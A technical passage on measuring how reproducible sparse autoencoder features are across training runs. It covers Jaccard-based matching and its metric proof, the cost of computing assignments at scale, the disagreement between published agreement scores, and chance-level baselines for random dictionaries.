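The loss between two features with the same firing set is zero, however different their activations. Suppose two features fire on the same 100 tokens. The first has an activation of 10 on ten of these tokens and 1 on the other 90. The second has the same values, but its ten strong activations fall on ten other tokens. The cosine between the two lists of activations is $280/1090$, or 0.26. Someone who labelled each feature from its ten strongest examples would read a different set of text for each.

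The loss doesn't depend on decoder directions either. Two features with identical activations and opposite directions have a loss of zero, but their layer error is 4, which is worse than having no partner.

Directions are therefore worth checking separately. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) proves that directions and activations can disagree completely even when the SAEs reconstruct every input exactly.

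Still, comparing firing sets can rule out matches. Ablating a feature changes nothing on tokens where it doesn't fire, so two features with disjoint firing sets never affect the model on the same token.

### Replacing Hamming cost with Jaccard distance

One repair for frequency domination is to use the Jaccard distance, which is one minus the Jaccard coefficient:

$$J(S, T) = 1 - \frac{|S \cap T|}{|S \cup T|} .$$

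The distance $J$ is 0 for identical sets and 1 for disjoint ones, with $J(\varnothing, \varnothing) = 0$ by convention. In the common pair from the earlier example, both versions fire on 95,000 of the 105,000 tokens where either fires, so their distance is about 0.095.

| | Total Hamming cost | Total Jaccard distance |
|---|---|---|
| One common pair | 10,000 | 0.095 |
| 100 disjoint rare pairs | 10,000 | 100 |

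The Jaccard version also matches A2 with B2. This pairing, with A1 matched to B1, gives a total of $0.33 + 0.98 = 1.31$, while the pairing that FARO loss uses gives $0.95 + 0.95 = 1.90$.

The result is still a metric. The first step is to show that Jaccard distance obeys the triangle inequality. Put all the tokens in a random order, and let $m(S)$ be the first token that belongs to $S$, or a special symbol if $S$ is empty. For non-empty sets, the first token from $S \cup T$ is equally likely to be any of its members, and $m(S) = m(T)$ exactly when that token belongs to both sets. So $J(S, T)$ is the probability that $m(S) \neq m(T)$, and the convention for empty sets fits this too. Whenever $m(S) \neq m(W)$, $m(T)$ must differ from at least one of them. Hence

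$$J(S, W) \le J(S, T) + J(T, W) .$$

The rest of the proof for FARO loss needs little change. Reordering the columns of both matrices in the same way still leaves the total unchanged. Extra empty columns also have no effect, because $J(S,T) \le J(S,\varnothing) + J(\varnothing,T)$, so pairing $S$ with $T$ never adds more to the total than pairing each with an empty column. The total is zero only if every live feature has an exact copy, and swapping the two matrices does not change it.

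The triangle inequality also guarantees that at least one matching with the smallest total distance pairs exact copies with each other. Suppose both runs contain a feature $R$, but a matching pairs run A's copy with $D$ and run B's copy with $C$. Pairing the two copies with each other, and $C$ with $D$, cannot increase the total distance, because $J(C, D) \le J(C, R) + J(R, D)$. The same argument works for Hamming distance.

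The assignment with the highest average cosine can break up an exact match, because one minus the cosine is not a metric. Suppose run A has directions at 0 and 45 degrees in a plane, and run B has directions at 45 and 90 degrees. Matching the two 45-degree directions leaves 0 paired with 90, for a total cosine of $1 + 0 = 1$. Pairing 0 with 45 and 45 with 90 gives a higher total of $0.71 + 0.71 = 1.41$.

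Jaccard distance has drawbacks too. Pairing two disjoint features adds 1 to the total distance, while giving each an empty partner adds 2, so minimising the total favours pairing features that have nothing in common. Under Hamming distance, the two options tie. Jaccard distance is also large when a narrow feature lies inside a broad one. If one feature fires on 50 tokens and the other fires on those 50 and 450 more, the distance is 0.9.

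Since every live feature now has the same weight, the many rare ones largely determine the total, and they are also the hardest to measure. A feature that fires once in 20,000 tokens fires about 50 times in a million tokens but only about five times in 100,000, which is too few to reliably tell an overlap of 0.4 from one of 0.6. It makes sense to report the Jaccard version separately for rare and common features, and to leave out features with too few firings.

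### Firing overlap between trained SAEs

The nearest published precedent for the Jaccard version is Schuster's comparison of SAEs trained on two models of gene expression, multiDGD and Geneformer. Schuster computed the Jaccard distance between every pair of features and used the Hungarian algorithm to find the best one-to-one pairing. But each feature's set contained gene-ontology terms, which are standard labels for what genes do, instead of the inputs on which the feature fired.

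The matched pairs had an average similarity of 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though all 2,499 terms associated with features of the first SAE also appeared in the second. So two SAEs can cover the same concepts but divide them among features very differently. Differences in set size may explain part of the low similarity, since features had 95 terms on average in one SAE and 49 in the other. Even if a set of 95 terms contains all the terms in a set of 49, their similarity is only about 0.5.

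Mendoza-Smith compared firing sets across seeds, using two SAEs with 4,096 features each, trained on a layer of the small language model Pythia-70M. For 68% of features, the nearest neighbour in the other run had a Jaccard overlap below 0.1. A one-to-one pairing cannot give any feature a closer partner, so at least 68% of pairs in the Jaccard version of FARO would have a Jaccard distance above 0.9, and the average distance would be at least 0.61. But Mendoza-Smith trained these SAEs on only 200,000 tokens, and longer training might have produced more agreement.

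The seed comparison was a baseline for a study of Expander SAEs, which save memory by allowing each decoder direction only a few non-zero coordinates. Mendoza-Smith chose firing overlap because such a sparse direction can't have a high cosine with one spread evenly over all coordinates, even if the two features fire on the same tokens. Firing sets therefore have an advantage when the two SAEs have different architectures.

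Between two seeds of the standard SAE, 68% of features had no match above 0.1. The share of Expander features with no such match in a standard SAE was 85% with seven non-zero coordinates per direction, 68% with 50, and 60% with 200.

Rare features would also be expected to have low overlap. When Mendoza-Smith replaced the Expander features' firing sets with random sets of the same size, 97% had no match above 0.1 in the seven-coordinate case, and practically all had none in the 200-coordinate case. The real features matched better, but many were still far from a match. Even with 200 coordinates, only 57 of 4,096 features had an overlap above 0.5. These 57 fired on a median of 2.8% of tokens, compared with 0.8% for features with an overlap below 0.1. If seeds differ in the same way, FARO loss will make two runs look more alike than the Jaccard version does, because it gives most weight to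 the features that agree best.

Suvorikova and colleagues compare whole dictionaries with a method that retains activation strength. They define a feature's energy as its average squared activation and weight each feature by its share of the SAE's total energy. They then use optimal transport to find the way of moving one SAE's weights onto the other's that gives the smallest total, where each unit of weight moved between two features adds $2(1 - \rho)$ and $\rho$ is the cosine between their activations. Unlike FARO loss, this method can split a feature's weight among several partners. If every activation were 0 or 1, a feature's energy would equal its firing rate, so frequent features count for more here as well.

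Suvorikova and colleagues trained SAEs with five seeds on three language models, at widths of 3,072 and 6,144 features, and sorted the features by energy. The strongest features, which held half of the total energy, accounted for 16–29% of the transport cost. The weakest, which held a tenth of the energy, accounted for 28–40%. Strong features agreed much better across seeds than weak ones, so a score that weights all features equally would show more disagreement than the Bayesian distance does.

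The choice of text also matters because it determines which features fire and how often. On a very small model, TinyStories-1M, the transport cost between the same SAEs was 2.6% higher for stories about family than for stories about animals. About two thirds of the difference came from changes in the features' weights and the rest from changes in how they fired together. In the three larger models, with ten seeds each, the difference between topics was not clearly distinguishable from zero. A comparison of decoder directions doesn't depend on the choice of text because it uses none.

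Some studies report agreement in direction and activation separately. Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026), in *PHYSSAE*, do so for SAEs trained on neural networks that solve physics equations, because the two can differ. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* found that longer training increased the agreement between decoder directions, but agreement between activations lagged behind. It is therefore still necessary to check where the features fire, even when the cosine between their directions is high.

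### Computing the pairing for 131,072 features

Comparing two SAEs with 131,072 features each requires a cost table with 17.2 billion entries, or about 69 gigabytes at four bytes per entry. The largest samples that Dahl and colleagues analysed have 94 features. Since running time grows as the cube of the number of features, comparing the two SAEs would take nearly three billion times as many steps as comparing two of those samples.

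Computing the overlaps is manageable because so few features fire at once. If 32 features are active per token in each run, each token adds one to the overlap of $32 \times 32 = 1{,}024$ pairs. A million tokens require about a billion additions, so at most 6% of the table can be non-zero. The full table doesn't have to be in memory either. *Scalable Feature Matching Across Large Data Collections* (Degras, 2021) describes a method that computes matching costs as it needs them. It uses squared Euclidean distance, which equals Hamming distance for columns of zeros and ones. But each assignment still takes cubic time, and the method's efficiency gains come mainly when there are many datasets to match.

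The solver only has to consider pairs of features that overlap. Once dead features are removed and the smaller run is padded to $K$ columns, the total distance in the Jaccard version is $K$ minus the summed similarity of the matched pairs. Disjoint pairs add nothing to that sum, so a solver can leave them out and assign the remaining partners arbitrarily at the end.

Dropping every pair with a similarity below $\tau$ shrinks the problem further and raises the average cost by less than $\tau$, because each pair in the best assignment loses less than $\tau$. It also leaves each feature $S$ with at most $k/\tau$ candidates. Only $k$ of the other run's features are active on each token, so their overlaps with $S$ add up to at most $k|S|$, and each candidate must share at least $\tau|S|$ tokens with $S$.

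With $k = 32$ and $\tau = 0.05$, each feature has at most 640 candidates, so the table shrinks to 84 million entries, 0.5% of its full size. The number of steps a sparse assignment solver takes grows as $F(E + F \log F)$, where $E$ is the number of remaining entries. Here, that is about 200 times fewer steps than $F^3$, and the error in the average cost is less than 0.05.

The random orders in the triangle proof also allow a quick estimate of similarity, using a method called MinHash. With 100 random orders of the tokens, MinHash finds the first token in each order on which each feature fires. The share of orders in which two features have the same first token estimates their Jaccard similarity, with a standard error of at most 0.05. This is accurate enough for choosing candidates, whose exact overlaps can then be computed from the firing sets.

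Greedy matching is faster still, and it always achieves at least half the best possible total similarity. Results for decoder directions suggest that simple rules often do much better than this minimum. Paulo and Belrose found that the Hungarian algorithm matched the vast majority of features with their nearest neighbours. When Gerasimov and colleagues replaced nearest-neighbour matching with one-to-one matching, the two sets of matched features had a Jaccard similarity of 0.978. Nobody appears to have tested whether simple rules also do this well for firing sets, where rare features can have many equally poor candidates.

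Suvorikova and colleagues use Sinkhorn iteration, which solves a smoothed version of the transport problem by repeatedly rescaling the rows and columns of a table. This avoids the cubic running time, but every feature then sends at least a little weight to every other feature. An SAE therefore has a transport cost above zero even when compared with itself, and a shuffled copy no longer gets a perfect score. At the strongest smoothing they tried, correcting for these self-comparison costs reduced the measured difference between the two story topics by about 75%. At half that strength or less, the correction made little difference.

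## How many features do two runs share when decoder directions are matched?

Most published comparisons of SAEs across seeds use decoder directions, but their results vary widely. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* reports that TopK SAEs share fewer than 2% of their features across seeds, while *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) gives TopK SAEs an agreement score of 0.82 out of 1. The gap comes partly from differences between the SAEs and partly from how researchers score a match.

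### Four scores

Let $c_{ij}$ be the cosine between decoder direction $i$ of run A and decoder direction $j$ of run B, and let both runs have $F$ features.

The pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient, or PW-MCC, is the average absolute cosine under the best one-to-one pairing:

$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{F}\,\max_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{F} |c_{i,\pi(i)}| .$$

Song and colleagues recommend reporting it, averaged over all pairs of runs, whenever someone develops a new SAE design or trains an SAE for others to use.

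The mean maximum cosine drops the pairing and compares each feature with its nearest neighbour:

$$\text{mean maximum cosine} = \frac{1}{F} \sum_{i=1}^{F} \max_{j}\, c_{ij} .$$

The result can depend on which run comes first, so some researchers average the A-to-B and B-to-A values.

Paulo and Belrose use a stricter count. They solve the assignment problem twice, once with the cosines between decoder directions and once with the cosines $c^{enc}_{ij}$ between encoder rows. This gives two pairings, $\pi_D$ and $\pi_E$. A feature is shared if both pairings give it the same partner and both cosines are at least 0.7:

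$$\text{shared fraction} = \frac{1}{F}\,\#\{\, i : \pi_D(i) = \pi_E(i) = j,\;\; c_{ij} \ge 0.7,\;\; c^{enc}_{ij} \ge 0.7 \,\}.$$

The reappearance probability describes a single feature. Gerasimov and colleagues choose one run as the anchor, compare it with $N$ other runs, and count the runs in which the feature has a close enough neighbour:

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{N}\,\#\{\, k : \max_j c^{(k)}_{ij} \ge 0.7 \,\},$$

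where $c^{(k)}_{ij}$ is the cosine with direction $j$ of run $k$. Averaged over all features, this is the share of the anchor's features that have a neighbour above the threshold in a typical other run.

The three-feature example from the start of the report shows how the scores can differ. Written as cosines, its table is as follows.

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
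| A2 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| A3 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The best pairing is A1–B2, A2–B3 and A3–B1, so PW-MCC is 0.70 and two of the three pairs reach the threshold. A1, A2 and A3 have cosines of 0.90, 0.70 and 0.70 with their nearest neighbours, so the mean maximum cosine is 0.77 and all three features count as matched. In the other direction, only two of run B's three features count as matched, because B3 has no neighbour with a cosine above 0.60.

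The encoder condition can matter far more than this. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook used three seeds to train SAEs on images of handwritten digits, with and without an L2 penalty (a constant times the sum of the squared weights).

| | No penalty | L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Mean maximum cosine | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Features with a neighbour above 0.7 | 48% | 43% |
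| Shared fraction | 1.7% | 12.5% |

The penalty made the runs less alike by the first two measures but much more alike by the third. Without the penalty, nearly half the features had a close decoder neighbour, but hardly any also passed the encoder test. The penalty also kills many features, which lowers any average taken over the whole dictionary. Among live features, the shared fraction with the penalty was 22.5%.

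The choice between one-to-one pairing and nearest neighbours usually matters much less. Gerasimov and colleagues measured an overlap of 0.978 between the two rules. Geometry helps explain this. If two features of run A both have a cosine of $c$ with the same feature of run B, their cosine with each other is at least $2c^2 - 1$, which is 0.62 for $c = 0.9$. Two features from the same run can therefore share a very close nearest neighbour only if they are near-duplicates. Poorly matched features can share a nearest neighbour without being so similar, but most of them fall below the threshold under either rule.

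### Matches at 0.7 do not chain

A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees. If A's feature matches B's and B's matches C's, the angle between A's and C's can be as large as 91 degrees, which is a cosine of $2(0.7)^2 - 1 = -0.02$. Directions at 0, 45 and 90 degrees in a plane come close to this worst case, since each neighbouring pair has a cosine of 0.71 but the first and third are perpendicular. To guarantee a cosine of 0.7 between A and C, both matches would need a cosine of at least 0.92.

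The chain can also fail without an unlucky arrangement. Suppose A's and C's features each have a cosine of 0.7 with B's, and their components perpendicular to B's are orthogonal to each other. The cosine between A's and C's features is then $0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.49$, still well below the threshold.

As the earlier example of a broken-up exact match showed, one minus cosine is not a metric. The reason is that, for directions of length one, it equals half the squared distance:

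$$1 - \cos(d, d') = \tfrac12 \|d - d'\|^2 .$$

Squared distances break the triangle inequality even on a straight line. For two steps of length 1 in the same direction, the squared lengths add up to 2, but the squared total distance is 4.

Taking a square root at the end repairs this. In their theoretical analysis, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, measure the distance between two dictionaries by pairing their directions, adding up the squared distances, and taking the root of the smallest possible total. If $m$ is the average cosine under the best pairing, this distance equals $\sqrt{2F(1-m)}$. It obeys the triangle inequality by the same reordering argument that works for FARO loss, so the averages for three runs satisfy

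$$\sqrt{1 - m_{AC}} \;\le\; \sqrt{1 - m_{AB}} + \sqrt{1 - m_{BC}} .$$

The inequality also holds for PW-MCC, where taking the absolute value amounts to choosing the better sign for each pair of features. But if runs A and B score 0.8, and so do B and C, the inequality guarantees only that A and C score at least 0.2. With three runs, it is therefore better to compute all three scores.

A feature with reappearance probability $\hat{p}_i = 1$ has a close neighbour in every other run, but because matches do not chain, those neighbours need not match one another. Non-chaining also makes the result of pooling depend on the order of the features. Gerasimov and colleagues merge features from several runs one at a time, dropping any feature whose cosine with one already kept is at least 0.7. With directions at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, the pool ends up with one feature if the 45-degree direction comes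 first and two if the 0-degree direction does.

### From two runs to nine

Paulo and Belrose began with two TopK SAEs of 32,768 features each, trained on the output of the sixth feedforward layer of Pythia-160M, a small open language model. Both SAEs were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only their initial weights differed.

The matched cosines formed two groups, one high and one low. The average cosine was 0.72 when the encoder and decoder pairings gave a feature the same partner, and 0.33 when they gave it different partners. Paulo and Belrose call the poorly matched features "orphans". By their definition, 42% of features were shared. EleutherAI reported about 53% in a blog post on the same question, so the exact number is not very reliable.

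They then trained seven more SAEs and compared all 36 pairs. On average, about 35% of a run's features had no shared counterpart in any of the other eight. If every feature had the same independent 42% chance of recurring in each other run, only $0.58^8$, or about 1%, would be missing from all eight. So some features recur in most runs while others almost never do. The share of unique features was still falling slowly at nine runs, but a curve that levels off above zero fitted significantly better than one that falls to zero. That suggests some features would stay unique however many runs one trained, although nine runs are not much data to extrapolate from.

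Many orphans look like real features. Paulo and Belrose had a language model write an explanation of each feature, then scored how well the explanation separated text on which the feature fires from text on which it doesn't. Features shared by more runs scored higher on average, but many features unique to one run also scored well. One of these, with a score of 0.87, fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its assigned partner, with a cosine similarity of only 0.10, fires on short groups of characters inside longer words.

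On Llama 3 8B, a much larger model, SAEs with 131,000 features shared only 30%. Experiments on Pythia-160M point to some of the reasons two runs might share less:

- Wider SAEs shared a smaller fraction of their features.
- TopK SAEs with more active features per token (a larger $k$) also shared less.
- Longer training increased the overlap.
- The overlap was nearly constant across the middle layers and lower in the early layers and the last one.

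Shared initial weights could distort any of these comparisons. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. Features from two of these SAEs may match partly because the SAEs started with the same weights.

### An average near 0.80

Song and colleagues came to a more hopeful conclusion. They trained seven types of SAE on Pythia-160M's residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output. Each SAE had 16,384 features and was trained on 500 million tokens, and they ran each setting with three seeds. The best TopK setting reached a PW-MCC of 0.82. On Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 features and two seeds, the best PW-MCC was 0.79.

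The average conceals a steep dependence on how often a feature fires. For two TopK runs on Pythia-160M, the matched pairs had these cosines.

| Firings per million tokens | Features | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4–54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

This agrees with the finding that firing sets and activations also match best for the features that fire most. Paulo and Belrose found a similar pattern at the extremes, but many of their orphans fired more often than the average feature shared by all nine runs.

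To test whether feature pairs with high cosines have similar meanings, Song and colleagues had GPT-4.1 explain each feature from the ten passages on which it fired most strongly. For 20 pairs in each range of cosines, GPT-4.1 then rated how similar the two explanations were from 1 to 10.

| Cosine | Pairs | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07–0.11 | 34 | 1.7 |
| 0.11–0.20 | 311 | 2.2 |
| 0.20–0.34 | 975 | 3.3 |
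| 0.34–0.58 | 1,423 | 4.1 |
| 0.58–1.00 | 13,640 | 8.3 |

Features with similar directions clearly tend to get similar explanations. But the top cosine range runs from 0.58 to 1 and contains 83% of all pairs, so the table can't show whether 0.7 is a good threshold. The next range down, from 0.34 to 0.58, is mixed. In one pair there, both features fire on the word "yellow" and the explanations got a rating of 9, but a threshold of 0.7 would count the pair as unmatched. Ghosh and colleagues show an example from their own medium range, 0.4 to 0.6, that pairs a feature for cancer and other medical topics with one for mathematical expressions and code.

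### Reappearance across 96 runs

With only two runs, a feature either has a match or doesn't. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs, which is enough to estimate each feature's probability of having a match. Each SAE had 16,384 features, with 64 active per token, and was trained on a middle layer of GPT-2. As in Paulo and Belrose's experiment, all runs used the data in the same order.

The average reappearance probability was about 0.75, but few features were near that average. Many reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if its estimated probability is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. With 95 comparisons, that means at least 91 matches or at most four. About half the features were stable and about a tenth were unstable.

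These labels depend on the number of runs. A feature whose true probability of reappearing is 0.10 has a 3% chance of being labelled unstable with 95 comparisons, but a 39% chance with 20 comparisons, where an unstable feature can have at most one match. The comparison across GPT-2's layers used 21 runs per layer, so its counts are less certain than those from the 96 runs.

The unstable features fired less often, on an average of 0.18% of tokens versus 0.44% for the stable ones. They also responded more to spelling. Among features with reasonably accurate explanations, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of explanations for unstable features and 11% for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% for unstable features and 32% for stable ones. Given only the explanations, GPT-5 could tell the two groups apart 88% of the time.

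As Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell and then levelled off near 8%, while the stable share was still rising slowly at the end. Liu describes a more extreme case in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, using a small transformer trained on arithmetic. The reconstruction error stopped improving by epoch 20 (20 passes through the data), but the mean maximum cosine of TopK SAEs kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs. A low error is therefore weak evidence that the features have settled.

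Width had a less regular effect than Paulo and Belrose's results suggest. Each entry below gives the unstable share, then the stable share.

| Model and layer | 16,384 features | 32,768 features | 65,536 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 22% / 34% | 16% / 36% | 9% / 39% |
| GPT-2, layer 10 | 3% / 48% | 4% / 47% | 4% / 43% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 6% / 51% | 10% / 57% | 47% / 32% |
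| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | 1% / 56% | 1% / 55% | 2% / 48% |

Wider SAEs had fewer stable features on Gemma-2-2B, as expected, but were more stable on layer 4 of GPT-2. The nearest-neighbour rule may contribute to the GPT-2 result, since a wider dictionary offers each feature more candidates, but it can't be the whole explanation because the same rule gave the opposite result on Gemma-2-2B. Nearly half the features were unstable in the widest SAE on layer 7 of Pythia-160M, so a large stable share at one width doesn't guarantee one at another.

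### How 30% and 0.80 can both be right

A shared fraction of 30% is compatible with a PW-MCC of 0.80 because PW-MCC counts the cosine of every matched pair. A pair with a cosine of 0.65 adds 0.65 to the PW-MCC total but nothing to the shared fraction. Ghosh and colleagues compared an SAE trained on 5 million tokens with one trained on 500 million and found an average matched cosine of 0.45. The encoder and decoder pairings gave the same partner for 67% of features, but only 2.2% counted as shared. At 50 million tokens, the shared fraction was 29%.

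Those counts may not hold for different seeds. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the matched features have the same position in both SAEs. With thousands of features, this would be very unlikely unless the SAEs started from the same weights.

The difference in scoring still doesn't explain everything. If only 30% of pairs have a decoder cosine of at least 0.7, the average can't exceed $0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.79$. It would get that high only if those 30% matched perfectly and every other pair were just below the threshold, so a real dictionary would score much lower.

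Calculations from the published numbers show that Song and colleagues' runs agreed more than Paulo and Belrose's main pair, even on the same kind of score. For Song and colleagues' TopK runs on Pythia-160M, the average of 0.82 and the counts in the explanation table together imply that between 53% and 83% of pairs have a decoder cosine of at least 0.7. For Paulo and Belrose's main pair, the group averages of 0.72 and 0.33 imply an overall average between 0.49 and 0.72. The lower limit follows because at least the 42% of features that are shared must belong to the group with the higher average.

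Several differences between the experiments could account for this.

| | Model | Where the SAE reads | Features | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | Feedforward output | 32,768 | 42% shared |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | Feedforward network | 131,000 | 30% shared |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M | Residual stream | 16,384 | PW-MCC 0.82 |
| Song and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | Residual stream | 65,536 | PW-MCC 0.79 |
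| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | Residual stream | 16,384 | Average reappearance 0.75 |

Song and colleagues' SAEs on Pythia-160M were half as wide as Paulo and Belrose's, which could explain their higher overlap on that model. But their SAEs on Gemma-2-2B were twice as wide as Paulo and Belrose's on Pythia and still scored 0.79. The amount of training doesn't explain the difference either, since Paulo and Belrose trained on 16 times as many tokens, which should have increased their overlap.

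The score of 0.82 probably depends partly on how the sparsity setting was selected. Song and colleagues trained each type of SAE with several sparsity settings and reported the one with the highest PW-MCC. On Pythia-160M, the best TopK setting was $k = 20$, the smallest of the six they tried. This fits Paulo and Belrose's finding that a smaller $k$ increases overlap. On GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues likewise found 62% of features stable at $k = 32$ and 50% at $k = 80$. The 0.82 is evidence that high agreement is possible on Pythia-160M, but it doesn't estimate how well two SAEs agree when $k$ is chosen for another reason, such as better reconstruction.

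*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* reports low scores for ordinary TopK SAEs on the even smaller Pythia-70M. Their mean maximum cosine was at most 0.32, and fewer than 10% of features had a decoder neighbour with cosine above 0.7. An L2 weight penalty raised the shared fraction among live features from under 2% to about 35%, but it left only 1,699 of 16,384 features alive in the SAE that Jedryszek and Crook examined most closely. They suspect that much of the gain came from the smaller dictionary, but they did not train a small SAE without the penalty to check.

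### Is TopK or ReLU more stable?

The studies disagree about which type of SAE is more reproducible, but two of them agree on GPT-2. Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU SAEs trained with an L1 penalty shared more features than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity, and Gerasimov and colleagues found the same. Gerasimov and colleagues also included JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a separate activation threshold for each feature.

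| SAE type | Active features per token | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81% |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 62% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62% |

At about 60 active features, ReLU was far more stable but reconstructed the activations less well. The second and third rows have nearly the same explained variance, and ReLU is still more stable, so its looser fit is not the only reason for its stability. However, ReLU uses almost three times as many active features to reach that explained variance. Changing the cosine threshold did not change the order of the SAE types.

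Song and colleagues found the opposite on two other models. Their table includes Gated SAEs, which calculate separately whether a feature fires and how strongly.

| SAE type | PW-MCC, Pythia-160M | PW-MCC, Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Gated | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| JumpReLU | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| ReLU with L1 | 0.47 | 0.57 |

Dead features may explain much of the conflict. Song and colleagues report that their ReLU SAEs had more dead and very rare features than their TopK SAEs, and that many of the matched cosines were near zero. PW-MCC gives these features the same weight as any others. If dead features had an average cosine of 0.1 and live ones agreed as well as in the TopK runs, nearly half the dictionary would have to be dead to produce a score of 0.47. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments, 81% of ReLU features were stable, so dead features can't have made up more than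 about a fifth of the dictionary. They trained with an extra loss term that gives dead features a chance to recover.

The range of settings may also have favoured TopK. On Pythia-160M, the ReLU SAE scored highest with the strongest L1 penalty that Song and colleagues tried, and the TopK SAE scored highest with the smallest $k$. Either might have scored higher outside the range tested, and the two best settings may not have produced the same number of active features. On Gemma-2-2B, the best L1 penalty was in the middle of the range and ReLU still scored well below TopK, so the range of settings can't explain that result.

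In the first version of their paper, Song and colleagues misattributed Paulo and Belrose's 30% to standard ReLU SAEs, which made the disagreement look like a success for TopK. Paulo and Belrose compared activation functions only on GPT-2, and their other experiments appear to have used TopK. The 2026 version no longer attributes the figure to a particular type of SAE.

Ghosh and colleagues provide some evidence for ReLU SAEs outside GPT-2, though they varied the training data and not the seed. On Gemma-2-2B, the ReLU SAE trained on 50 million tokens shared 47% of its features with the one trained on 500 million. The figure was 29% for BatchTopK, a variant that picks the largest activations across a batch of tokens instead of for each token separately.

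The evidence that ReLU is more stable than TopK is strongest on GPT-2, where two groups found this at similar sparsity. It is still unclear which is more stable on Pythia and Gemma. Computing PW-MCC over live features only, with equal numbers of active features per token, would show how much of TopK's higher score is due to ReLU's dead features.

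## What score would two unrelated dictionaries get?

Two unrelated dictionaries would score above zero on PW-MCC and the mean maximum cosine. Both scores are computed from the best matches among thousands of candidates, and among thousands of random directions a few will be fairly close by chance. Whether a score of 0.3 shows real agreement in a given experiment therefore depends on the chance level, which is the score that two unrelated dictionaries of the same sizes and dimension would get.

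### The best of many random directions

The cosine between one decoder direction from run A and a single random direction in $d$ dimensions is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size, or 0.036 for $d = 768$, and is negative as often as positive. If we rotate the axes so that the first one lies along A's direction, the cosine is the random direction's first coordinate. The squares of the random direction's $d$ coordinates add up to one and all have the same average, so the squared cosine averages $1/d$.

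Now let run B have $K$ random directions. For large $d$ the cosine roughly follows a normal distribution, and the probability that it exceeds $t$ falls about as fast as $e^{-dt^2/2}$. The expected number of B's directions above $t$ is then about $K e^{-dt^2/2}$, and the best match lies near the $t$ at which this number drops to one:

$$K e^{-dt^2/2} = 1 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad t = \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln K}{d}} .$$

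For $K = 16{,}384$ and $d = 768$, the formula gives $\sqrt{19.4/768} = 0.16$. This is slightly too high because the formula omits a factor that makes large cosines rarer. The exact distribution gives an average best cosine of 0.14, or 0.15 if the score ignores signs. One-to-one pairing lowers the average slightly because two features can't share a partner.

Dictionary size matters little because it enters the formula through a logarithm. Going from 16,384 to 131,072 features raises the rough value only from 0.16 to 0.18. Dimension matters much more, which is a problem for small synthetic tests. With 64 directions in 8 dimensions, the formula gives 1.02, but a cosine cannot exceed 1. *Phase Transition in Limiting Distributions of Coherence of High-Dimensional Random Matrices* (2011) proves that the usual approximation for the largest cosine among random directions needs $\ln K$ to be small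 compared with $\sqrt{d}$. This test doesn't meet that condition, since $\ln K$ is 4.2 and $\sqrt{d}$ is 2.8.

A formula that also works in low dimensions comes from Zhang (2015), in *Spherical Cap Packing Asymptotics and Rank-Extreme Detection*. For large $K$, the largest absolute cosine is close to

$$\sqrt{1 - K^{-2/(d-1)}} ,$$

which is 0.83 for 64 directions in 8 dimensions. With so few directions it still runs high, and the exact average is 0.74 for signed cosines. About 68% of the features would have a neighbour above the usual threshold of 0.7, even if neither SAE had learned anything.

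Zhang also proves that, for large $K$, a random direction is very unlikely to do much better than this, no matter how the $K$ directions are arranged. So the ceiling still applies when one of the two dictionaries is trained.

Early SAE research found many matches that were no closer than chance. *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Small Transformers*, a replication study on 128-dimensional activations, found that the best cosines between dictionaries formed two clusters, one near 1 and one between 0.25 and 0.4. The lower cluster was about where random directions would fall. *Sparse Autoencoder features are bimodal* then compared 1,024 features with a dictionary of 8,192. Among features whose best cosine was below 0.5, the distribution was nearly identical to that of random vectors. The cosines alone don't show whether such features are dead, fit noise, or are real features that the larger dictionary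 missed.

The orphans that Paulo and Belrose found have an average cosine of 0.33, about twice the chance level of 0.15 for 32,768 features in 768 dimensions. These features resemble their partners more than random directions would, though not necessarily because the runs learned anything similar.

### Scores measured against random dictionaries

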